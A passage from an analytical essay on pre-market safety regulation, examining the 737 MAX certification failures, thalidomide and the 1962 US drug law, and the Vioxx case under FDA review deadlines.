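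Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, the badly calibrated replacement sensor and the missing log entry. Mistakes in Indonesia contributed to the crash, but a single faulty sensor should not be able to put an airliner into a dive. Boeing and the FAA had certified the aircraft on the assumption that its pilots would deal with such a fault, but the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

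The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November telling pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself. In December its engineers estimated that as many as 15 more of these aircraft would crash over the life of the fleet if Boeing left the software unchanged. The FAA let the MAX keep flying, relying on the directive while Boeing worked on new software.

That decision made some sense on the FAA's figures. The agency had estimated fifteen crashes over several decades, in a fleet that would grow to thousands of aircraft. With only a few hundred flying, that implied a small chance of a crash in the next few months. But the FAA had assumed that almost every crew would react correctly, and Boeing had still not given it the simulator result that cast doubt on this.

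On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after the plane took off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in six minutes. The crew cut power to the stabiliser, as the directive advised, but could not move it back by hand at the speed they were flying. After power returned, MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died. American and French investigators later said that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, though they didn't dispute that MCAS had pushed the nose down. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

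The FAA had accepted a similar risk with the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in the 1970s. McDonnell Douglas was racing Lockheed's TriStar to sell a wide-body jet to much the same airlines, and the DC-10 entered service first, in 1971. Its rear cargo door opened outwards, and ground staff could close it without fully engaging the latches. The door had already blown out in a ground test in 1970. In June 1972 it came off an American Airlines flight over Windsor, Ontario, and the sudden loss of pressure made part of the cabin floor collapse onto the control cables. The pilots managed to land. FAA staff wanted a mandatory order, but the head of the agency settled for the manufacturer's promise to have airlines modify the door. In March 1974 the door failed near Paris on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 whose records wrongly showed the full modification. The crash killed 346 people, the same number as the two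 MAX accidents combined. Both the DC-10 and the TriStar had to pass FAA certification, but this had not removed the pressure to hurry. After Windsor the FAA had enough evidence of the hazard to order the modification, but it chose not to.

### What the FAA did with its powers after 2019

The grounding in the United States lasted 20 months. The first two safety issues the FAA (2021) listed in its review of the aircraft were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands. Before the MAX could return, Boeing had to make MCAS compare both sensors, limit it to one activation per event and leave pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had spent years trying to avoid. In January 2020 the company expected the grounding to cost more than $18 billion, at least 45 times what it could have owed Southwest.

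In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must review critical design features before it delegates decisions about them, and it can penalise managers who interfere with delegated staff. After December 2022, the FAA could no longer certify aircraft under exceptions like the one for the MAX's missing fault display. As the deadline approached, Boeing still lacked approval for the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, and Congress exempted them in return for additional safety equipment across the fleet.

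Approval of a design is weak evidence that the factory builds it well. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that should have held it. No one died. The FAA responded by capping MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. It lifted that limit in autumn 2025, and Boeing now builds 47 a month, according to Journal de l'économie's *300 avions commandés depuis 2019 et pas un seul livré* (2026). The FAA must still approve any increase. Boeing's chief executive hopes to reach 52 a month in 2027, tv3.lt's *Po metų vėlavimų* reports.

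Unlike a type certificate, a production cap removes the incentive to rush once a factory reaches its limit. For much of 2024, though, Boeing built fewer than the 38 planes a month the cap allowed, partly because of a strike, so the cap reduced output less than the figure suggests.

The FAA had also let Boeing's unit issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs. It ended this for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternate weeks, and the agency compared the results. The FAA (2026) announced that after eight months it had found similar production quality in both sets, and it returned the whole job to Boeing from 20 July 2026. The trial was sensible, but it tested only checks at the end of production, so it can't show whether Boeing's representatives would now report an awkward fact about a new design.

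### The MAX 7 and the MAX 10

Boeing planned to deliver the MAX 7 in 2019 and the MAX 10 in 2020. The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 and the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. Airlines expect the first deliveries of both in 2027.

The FAA (2026) emphasised that on the MAX 7 it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and expected pilot responses. It had also required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts. Boeing (2026) reported more than 1,000 hours of flight and ground testing since 2018. It attributed the difficulties partly to the pandemic and to new certification processes, so not all of the delay reflects how strict the approval process was.

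Some of the delay came from a fault found in testing. The engines' anti-ice system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the surrounding structure. The MAX 8 and MAX 9, which were already carrying passengers, had the same system, so the FAA had to restrict how their pilots used it. Boeing had to redesign the system before the FAA would approve the MAX 7.

For the MAX 10, Boeing flew more than 2,000 hours of tests and developed an improved angle-of-attack system, which cross-checks the sensors much as the engineer's 2013 proposal would have checked airspeed. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), the approval triggers the fleet-wide upgrade that Congress demanded, which airlines must complete by October 2029.

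### The four measures

Pre-market approval did little to delay the original MAX. Boeing chose a design that could be certified quickly, and the aircraft entered service in May 2017, slightly ahead of its original schedule. The later versions were delayed by six or seven years, the clearest delay in the case. But that delay followed two crashes and a new law, and Boeing needed some of the time to correct its own mistakes.

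Certification required extensive testing before 2017, but Boeing never tested the final version of MCAS for the failure that caused both crashes. Boeing also had a reason to present MCAS as nothing new, because a new function would bring more scrutiny and possibly simulator training. Unlike the firms in the worked example, Boeing could influence what the FAA looked at. The extra scrutiny after 2019 produced better evidence, and the anti-ice fault shows that it benefited passengers on aircraft the FAA had already approved.

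Being first became less profitable after the accidents, when the grounding cost Boeing far more than it had hoped to save on training. But Boeing kept its customers. By mid-2026 the MAX family had more than 7,200 orders, of which Boeing had delivered about 2,300, and airlines had ordered 1,678 of the MAX 10 before it was certified. Airbus is the only other large supplier of comparable jets and has a long waiting list, so an airline that wants to punish Boeing by switching may have to wait years for replacements. This weakens one of the pressures that discourage manufacturers from cutting corners.

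Certification did not keep the faulty MCAS out of service, and 346 people died in two crashes. The FAA had the legal power to ground the fleet after the first crash, which would have prevented the second. Its estimate of 15 more crashes without a fix roughly indicates what the eventual redesign prevented, although the agency had concluded from the same calculation that it could safely wait.

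## Thalidomide and the American drug law of 1962

In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell, a drug company in Cincinnati, applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier, kept asking for better evidence until reports arrived from abroad that the drug caused severe birth defects. Her review became the FDA's most famous success. In 1962 Congress gave the agency much greater powers. Economists have argued since the early 1970s over whether the delays in drug approval that followed did more harm than the new powers prevented.

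### A gate that opened by itself

American law had required safety evidence for new drugs since 1938. In 1937, the Massengill company had sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and 107 people died. Massengill had never tested the product for toxicity, and no law required it to. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, the company's only offence was calling the product an elixir, a name reserved for solutions in alcohol.

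Under the 1938 act, a company had to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug and show that it was safe. The agency then had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180. If it did nothing in that time, the company could start selling, so a drug could reach the market because a reviewer was too busy to assess it.

Kelsey's supervisors gave her the thalidomide application because they expected it to be simple. She remembered them saying, “There will be no problems with sleeping pills,” as quoted in WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The German firm Chemie Grünenthal had sold the drug without prescription since 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries were using it. Kelsey thought Merrell's evidence was poor and asked for more. Each request could reset the 60-day clock, which happened several times, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American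 babies* (2024).

Her first specific worry was nerve damage in adults. According to Smithsonian Magazine, she told Merrell she suspected it had known about the damage and left it out of the application. She then asked what a drug that harmed adult nerves might do to a foetus. Wartime research on malaria drugs had taught her that a foetus can react to a drug differently from an adult. Merrell had no good answer, and the law didn't require it to test the drug in pregnancy.

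In late 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Kelsey had asked the right question, but the evidence came from children harmed abroad. If the application had taken effect after 60 days, American doctors would have been prescribing the drug for about a year before the warning.

### Harm abroad and in the United States

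Thalidomide injured about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, and killed many more before birth, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. West Germany had no effective drug law at the time. Britain, where the Distillers company sold thalidomide from 1958, required firms to register new drugs but relied mainly on checks after they went on sale.

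Canada, like the United States, required companies to submit safety evidence, but it allowed thalidomide onto the market in 1961. East Germany never approved the drug. The outcome depended on what reviewers were willing to accept as well as on the law.

The 1938 act applied to sales, and the government did little to control drugs that companies gave to doctors for research. While Kelsey was holding up the application, Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. A trial of that size, with so little control over who took the drug, looks more like early marketing than research.

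The FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States. According to US Thalidomide Survivors, a group that considers the official total wrong, nine of the mothers had taken samples from American companies and the other eight had apparently obtained the drug abroad. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia instead attributes all 17 to the trials. A lawsuit reported by Scientific American alleged that another company, Smith, Kline & French, had tested thalidomide on 875 Americans in 1956 and 1957, including pregnant women, and that at least one baby was malformed. Even if the real number is several times the official one, it is far smaller than West Germany's, although the United States had more than three times as many people.

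### What the 1962 law changed

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. His main complaint was that companies charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. His bill had lost most of its force by the summer of 1962, when newspapers reported Kelsey's story and the scale of Merrell's trials. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October.

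The new law ended automatic approval, so a company now had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug. The company also had to prove that the drug worked for its claimed use, with evidence from “adequate and well-controlled investigations”. The FDA gained control over claims in prescription drug advertisements. The law also applied the new standard of effectiveness to drugs the agency had cleared since 1938, and by the early 1970s the FDA had classed about 600 medicines as ineffective and forced them off the market.

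Companies also had to send the FDA their animal results and a plan before testing a drug on people, and the agency could stop a trial at any point. Its regulations divided human testing into phases:

- **Phase 1** usually involves a few dozen healthy volunteers. Researchers look for side effects and find out which doses people can tolerate.
- **Phase 2** involves up to a few hundred patients with the disease. Researchers narrow down the dose and look for early signs that the drug works.
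- **Phase 3** compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. It provides most of the evidence for approval.

Studies after approval are often called phase 4. A company can still lose interest in these, as the unfinished commitments from 2008 showed.

Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue, in an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide disaster and has caused more deaths than the drug did. They are right that requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, since it did put people to sleep. But the rules on human trials did address the American cases, because they would have required Merrell to show the FDA a plan before giving the drug to 20,000 people.

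### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure the law's cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient no one had previously sold in the United States. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

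To estimate what would have happened without the law, he assumed that companies aim for a stock of drugs that grows with the size of the market, and that each year they close part of the gap between that target and the drugs they already have. He fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 on prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. It implied that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year, and it predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. About 25 fewer a year appeared, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

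The first objection to Peltzman's analysis is that new drug introductions were already falling, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. His equation explains that fall by market conditions and predicts a recovery that never came. An equation fitted to 15 annual figures is not strong evidence about the next eight years, but a comparison with Britain gives him some support. The United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for every one in Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many as Britain from 1966 to 1971.

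A second problem is that Peltzman's method counts the effects of anything else that changed in 1962 as effects of the law. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that thalidomide would have made doctors and drug companies more cautious even if the entire FDA staff “had gone fishing”, and Peltzman's equation has no variable for such caution.

He then estimated what the missing drugs were worth to patients, using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. He put the surplus from each year's new drugs at $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million a year after it. The $42 million annual loss lasts for as long as people would have used the missing drugs. If it were permanent, its present value at a 10% discount rate would be $420 million. The law added another loss of this kind every year.

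Peltzman weighed this against the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for their new drugs should have dropped once doctors had tried them, but it hardly dropped over four years. After adjusting for this, and adding about $50 million for weaker price competition, he concluded that the law cost consumers the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases. He thought the law reduced waste so unselectively that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect.

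This conclusion assumes that doctors can tell whether a drug works by prescribing it. Often they can't, because many patients recover anyway and others feel better after taking a placebo, which is why the law required controlled trials. Doctors were still prescribing many of the 600 medicines that the FDA later removed, so steady sales are poor evidence that a drug works.

Peltzman checked his result against expert opinion by searching the American Medical Association's drug evaluations for drugs that were of doubtful value or no better than a cheaper alternative. He found 16 among the 80 new drugs it had evaluated from 1960 to 1962, and nine among the 94 from 1964 to 1970. The share fell from 20% to just under 10%, but he judged the difference too uncertain to accept. Even on pessimistic assumptions, he estimated the waste avoided at only $100 million to $150 million a year, well below the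 loss.

The larger gap in Peltzman's calculation is that it omits other new drugs, mostly combinations of existing ingredients, which he assumed had no net value. Companies introduced about 298 of these a year before 1962 and only 94 a year afterwards. The medical association was particularly critical of combinations, so some of the law's benefit probably came from the drop in their number. Peltzman also left out safety, which he treated in a separate study. There he concluded that accounting for very harmful and very beneficial drugs made the law's net cost larger.

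### Britain as a comparison

Five years later, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, tried to separate the law's effects from other changes by comparing the United States with Britain. Britain had experienced the thalidomide disaster and had access to the same science, but its rules were looser. It began reviewing drugs for safety before sale in 1963 and did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's laboratories discovered and brought to market per $10 million of research spending, in 1963 dollars.

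| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 1962–66 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1966–70 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 1970–74 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Between the first period and the third, output per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened in the United States without the law, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. More detailed versions of the calculation give a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. Other causes, such as scientific opportunities running out or better safety tests that companies would have adopted anyway, would still account for most of the total rise in cost.

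Grabowski and colleagues made choices that should understate the law's effect. They counted the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, but British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so the American rules probably made some British research more expensive. The weak point is their baseline, which includes only two years of British data from before 1962. The last row offers some support for their view, since Britain's output per research dollar fell by more than half once it required proof of effectiveness.

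Their work undermines Peltzman's claim that the law explains the entire decline, but it supports his claim that the law had a large effect. The FDA had already disputed that there was a real decline. In a 1974 speech, its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same. There was no agreed list of important drugs to test this against, but most academics' lists showed a decline.

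### The drug lag and beta-blockers

A drug lag is the delay between a medicine's availability in one country and its approval in another. The main evidence for the idea came from the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, Wardell (1973) found that between 1962 and 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. He later concluded that Britain had probably lost little by admitting ineffective drugs, though its patients had suffered more toxic effects from new drugs.

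Heart drugs showed the widest differences. The FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while several appeared in Britain, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*. American doctors still had older drugs that lowered blood pressure, so patients did not go untreated, but they had less choice and sometimes less comfort.

The most cited deaths blamed on delayed approval involve beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce its workload. Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Critics multiply figures like this by the years of delay and get totals in the tens of thousands. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a collection of such arguments, concludes that the FDA kills more people than it saves.

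Practolol is an awkward example because it damaged the eyes, skin and abdominal lining of some British patients, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. American doctors could also prescribe another beta-blocker, propranolol, from the late 1960s. The FDA at first approved it only for irregular heartbeat, but doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes.

The timing of the evidence matters even more. Smaller trials in the 1970s had suggested that beta-blockers prevented deaths after a heart attack, but the clearest proof came in 1981, from a large Norwegian trial of timolol. The FDA approved timolol for that use the same year. Some Americans probably died because the FDA was slow to approve beta-blockers and to widen their uses. But blaming the agency for every death between the first suggestive trial and 1981 assumes that doctors everywhere already knew what the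 Norwegian trial found. I would treat 10,000 deaths a year as an upper limit on the harm.

The lag lasted well beyond the 1970s. *The drug lag issue* (1992), a review, found that most studies put the United States among the slower countries, along with Sweden and Norway, and Britain and West Germany among the fastest. This changed after the FDA began charging companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In the 2000s it approved most new drugs before its European and Canadian counterparts did, so a country can require proof of effectiveness without being slow. But comparing approval dates doesn't show that the requirement has no drawbacks, because the other countries required similar proof by then and the comparison leaves out drugs that no company developed.

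### A race or a tax on everyone

If the law had slowed a race, being first should have become less valuable compared with being second, but the available figures don't show this. The average new drug's early sales rose from about $1.7 million a year for drugs introduced in 1957–61 to $3.2 million for those introduced in 1967–71. The whole market slightly more than doubled, so the average new drug's share fell a little. Peltzman also found that a new drug captured about the same share of prescriptions before and after the law.

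Drug development in general became less profitable. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the pre-tax return on drug research fell from 22.8% in the early 1960s to 6.6% for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972. A lower return would discourage a company working alone as much as one racing a rival. No one separated drugs that several companies were developing from those that only one was, so the totals could hide a smaller effect on races. But the evidence looks much more like a burden on all drug development than one on races in particular.

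The 1962 law did not burden all companies equally. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms, which could spread the cost of trials over more products and countries. To avoid the delay in American approval, these firms also increasingly launched drugs discovered in American laboratories first, or only, in Britain. British patients then took the early risk, much as West Germans had with thalidomide.

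### The four measures

Pre-market review kept thalidomide off the American market. After 1962 it also delayed the launch of other drugs. The average time the FDA took to approve a new drug rose from seven months to 27 months by 1967. The time from a company's first spending on a drug to the drug's launch was about two and a half years in the mid-1950s. Before the law passed, it had already risen to three and a half years, and in the early 1970s it was eight.

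The law's clearest effect was that companies tested more. Before 1962 the FDA could ask only whether a drug was safe, and many companies had never run a controlled trial to find out whether their drugs worked. About one in three drugs that entered human trials in the 1950s reached the market, compared with fewer than one in ten by the early 1970s. Some of the drugs that failed didn't work, and companies abandoned others because proving that they worked would have cost too much.

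After the 1962 law, drug research as a whole earned a lower return, and the companies best able to bear the cost strengthened their position. The financial reward for being first did not clearly shrink.

The 1938 law prevented far more harm from thalidomide than its weak control of trials allowed. The 1962 law's effect on harm is still disputed. The comparison with Britain suggests that fewer new drugs meant fewer toxic reactions, but they also meant fewer treatments for people who needed them. Peltzman measured the loss of treatments in dollars and Wardell measured it in lives, but neither had a reliable count of the disasters that stricter trials had prevented.

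## Vioxx, Celebrex and review deadlines at the FDA

Complaints about the drug lag eventually led to the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Under the act, drug companies pay a fee with each application, and the FDA spends the money on reviewers and promises to decide most applications by a deadline. The usual target was 12 months, which the agency later cut to 10. A drug that might be a significant improvement on existing treatments gets priority review, with a target of six months. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2014 the fees brought the FDA's drug centre $760 million a year (Wolfe, 2014).

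Pre-market approval can reduce the time pressure on competing firms, but the FDA's review deadlines put pressure on the regulator. The best-known example used by critics of the deadlines is Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that the FDA approved in May 1999 after a six-month review. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### Two painkillers, five months apart

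Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 helps cause pain and swelling, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so people who take these drugs for years often get ulcers. In the 1990s several companies raced to sell a drug that blocked only COX-2. The FDA gave both Celebrex and Vioxx priority review. It approved Celebrex, which Searle developed and Pfizer helped market, on 31 December 1998, and Vioxx on 20 May 1999.

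The new drugs relieved arthritis pain no better than the old ones and cost much more, so their selling point was less damage to the stomach. Merck's researchers had examined patients' stomachs with a camera after 12 weeks of treatment and found ulcers in more than a quarter of those on ibuprofen and in fewer than one in ten of those on Vioxx. But many such ulcers cause no symptoms, and the FDA did not accept the difference as proof that patients would have fewer serious bleeds. It required both drugs to carry the same stomach warning as the older painkillers. By then each company had begun a trial of about 8,000 patients, whose results it could use to ask for a milder warning.

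Celebrex brought in about $1.5 billion in 1999. In 2000, Merck spent about $160 million advertising Vioxx to American consumers, more than any company spent on any other medicine. Vioxx sales that year reached about $2.2 billion, against $2.6 billion for Celebrex, so launching less than five months after Celebrex had done little harm to Merck's sales. The rivalry probably sped up the spread of the two drugs more than their launch, and millions of people were taking them before anyone had followed large numbers of patients for long.

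### Why the approval trials missed the risk

COX-2 also helps blood vessels make a substance that discourages clots, while COX-1 helps blood cells called platelets make one that encourages them. A drug that blocks only COX-2 could therefore make clots more likely. In January 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania published evidence for this from volunteers who had taken the active ingredient of Celebrex.

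When the FDA approved Vioxx, it had safety data on about 5,000 people who had taken the drug, and the data showed no rise in heart attacks. Most of these patients had taken it for only weeks or months. This is normal, since most trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist.

The table shows how many heart attacks, strokes and similar events to expect in such trials. It uses the rates Merck measured years later, which were 0.78 events per 100 patients a year on a placebo and 1.50 on Vioxx.

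| Trial, with half the patients on each treatment | Events on placebo | Events on Vioxx | Could the gap be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients for six months | 2 | 4 | Very easily |
| 5,000 patients for six months | 10 | 19 | Yes |
| 8,000 patients for nine months | 23 | 45 | Unlikely |

Ulcers are common, so a trial with a few hundred patients was enough to show a difference in ulcers. A trial that could detect a doubling of heart risk had to be many times larger. Before approval, the FDA's rules did not require such a trial and the companies had no incentive to run one.

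### The VIGOR trial

Merck began its stomach trial, VIGOR, in January 1999, four months before the FDA approved Vioxx. In the trial, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis were given either 500 mg of naproxen twice a day or 50 mg of Vioxx a day, which was twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use in the most common form of arthritis. Half the patients stayed in the trial for nine months or more. Merck left out people with active, severe heart disease and did not allow low-dose aspirin, according to *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*.

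Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach events compared with naproxen. Kirchner reported in *Tips from Other Journals* that doctors would have to treat 41 patients for a year with Vioxx instead of naproxen to prevent one such event. But *Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Bombardier and Weaver, 2000) also reported heart attacks in 0.4% of patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen.

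Merck explained the gap by saying that naproxen protects the heart, as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or Vioxx was causing them. The size of the gap made Merck's explanation doubtful. If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen had to be preventing about 80% of heart attacks, while aspirin had prevented 44% in its best-known trial in healthy men. But there were so few heart attacks that the true figure for naproxen could have been anywhere from 30% to 90%, so Merck's explanation remained possible.

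The journal's editors revealed in 2005 that the paper had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, and that two Merck employees who co-wrote it had known of them months before publication. With those three included, there were 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 4 in the comparison group. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, outside researchers who used unpublished FDA data in 2002 also found that serious clotting events were significantly more common among patients on Vioxx.

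The Celebrex trial, CLASS, had a similar problem. Its investigators reported fewer ulcers with Celebrex after six months but did not disclose that they already had the 12-month results, which showed no advantage. The trial found no significant difference in heart attacks and strokes between Celebrex and two older painkillers. In both cases the FDA had fuller data than the doctors who read the journals, because the companies had to send their results to the agency.

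### From the warning to the withdrawal

Merck gave the FDA its VIGOR results in June 2000. An advisory committee discussed them in February 2001, and that September the agency reprimanded Merck for playing down the heart attacks in its promotion. The label changed in April 2002 to include the lower rate of serious stomach events with Vioxx, the heart attacks, and a caution about use in patients with heart disease. The FDA had approved the drug in six months, but it took 22 months to agree on a new label with Merck because no deadline applied to the label and the agency could not yet order a company to change one. Vioxx sales were still about $2.5 billion in 2003.

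Neither the FDA nor Merck ran a trial designed to measure the heart risk. The evidence came from APPROVe, a Merck trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, which compared 25 mg a day with a placebo in 2,586 people. There were 46 clotting events in the Vioxx group and 26 in the placebo group, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

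Merck's researchers at first said that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of use. If so, no six-month trial could have found it, however large. They dropped the 18-month claim in 2006 after correcting a statistical error. VIGOR had shown a gap within months, though at twice the dose.

Pfizer withdrew a similar drug, Bextra, in 2005. Celebrex stayed on sale with a stronger warning, and in 2016 a trial of about 24,000 patients found that moderate doses were no worse for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen. The FDA had approved Vioxx and Celebrex through the same process and on much the same kind of evidence, which gave it no way to tell which drug was more dangerous.

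### How many people Vioxx harmed

David Graham, a drug-safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues studied 1.4 million painkiller users insured by Kaiser Permanente, a Californian company. Those taking Vioxx were 59% more likely to develop serious coronary heart disease than those taking Celebrex, with a plausible range of 10% to 132%. Graham's team estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases in the United States, based on the relative risks in the VIGOR and APPROVe trials and the 107 million Vioxx prescriptions that American pharmacies had filled.

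APPROVe allows a rough check of Graham's range. If each prescription lasted a month, Americans took Vioxx for about 8.9 million patient-years. At 0.72 extra events per 100 patient-years, that gives about 64,000 extra events. Counting strokes raises this figure, but assuming that every patient took the lower dose and had the same low background risk as the people in the trial lowers it, because some patients took more and many arthritis patients were older and sicker. Graham's range is therefore plausible, though both calculations assume that short-term users ran the same risk as people who took the drug every day for years.

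His estimate of deaths is less well supported. He told a Senate committee in November 2004 that 30% to 40% of the people affected had probably died. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* points out that the extra heart attacks in VIGOR were all non-fatal, but the trial was too small to rule out a rise in deaths.

### Whether deadlines make approval less safe

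Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were four to five times as likely as drugs approved at other times to need a serious new warning or be withdrawn for safety reasons. According to Relias Media's *News Briefs*, the drugs approved at the deadline included Vioxx, Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol, all later withdrawn.

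The FDA could not reproduce the study's numbers. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, also objected that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported. If so, approval near a deadline would be normal and not a sign of haste. Carpenter and his co-authors admitted errors and published new figures that July, but Carpenter stood by the conclusion and said that the FDA's records contained mistakes too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected count, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others, Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* reported.

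Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few would noticeably change the result. Only 28% of the drugs fell near a deadline, which suggests that Throckmorton's count differed from the paper's. The pattern may also be due more to differences between the drugs than to rushed reviews. Reviewers can approve a clearly good drug early, while one with worrying data may take all the time available. If so, the drugs whose reviews missed the deadline should have been the most worrying, but they had fewer problems.

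Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, looked at the length of the review instead, allowing for how widely doctors prescribed each drug and how novel it was. Among 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, a review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious adverse reactions in the first two years on sale and 11% more deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, a US health-research agency. For an average drug, that is about 37 more reported reactions and six more reported deaths. Doctors and patients can file these reports without showing that the drug was to blame. A shorter review also gives patients ten more months of treatment, and for a good cancer or AIDS drug that benefit could easily outweigh the extra harm.

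Grabowski (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, studied drugs introduced over nearly the same period and found no significant link between review time and serious reactions. Drugs that were more novel caused more serious reactions, as did drugs launched in the US before, or soon after, their launch abroad. The finding on launch timing fits the history of thalidomide, when other countries' experience helped protect Americans.

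*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence that review speed and deadline pressure are separate matters. The study followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and FDA safety announcements. At least one of these affected 32% of the drugs, typically about four years after approval. Events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near a deadline, but less than half as frequent among those reviewed in under 200 days. A quick review may mean that the evidence was clear. Vioxx would have belonged to both groups, because the FDA reviewed it in 178 days and approved it just before its deadline.

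A longer review would probably not have caught the problem with Vioxx. A standard 12-month review would have ended in November 1999, about four months before the VIGOR results arrived. The FDA had only small, short trials, and its reviewers could not have found the risk by spending more time on them.

### Watching drugs after approval

Post-market surveillance has to find harms that the approval trials were too small to show. For most of the FDA's history, it relied on reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers, which work best when the harm is unusual. Doctors noticed the harm from thalidomide because they rarely saw babies with missing limbs. Heart attacks are common among elderly people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug.

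In 2007, after Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies and label changes for approved drugs and to fine companies that refuse. Congress also required the agency to build a system for searching insurance and medical records, now called Sentinel, which can compare the users of one drug with the users of another, much as Graham did. The results depend on someone choosing the right comparison, because people who get a new drug often differ from those who stay on an old one.

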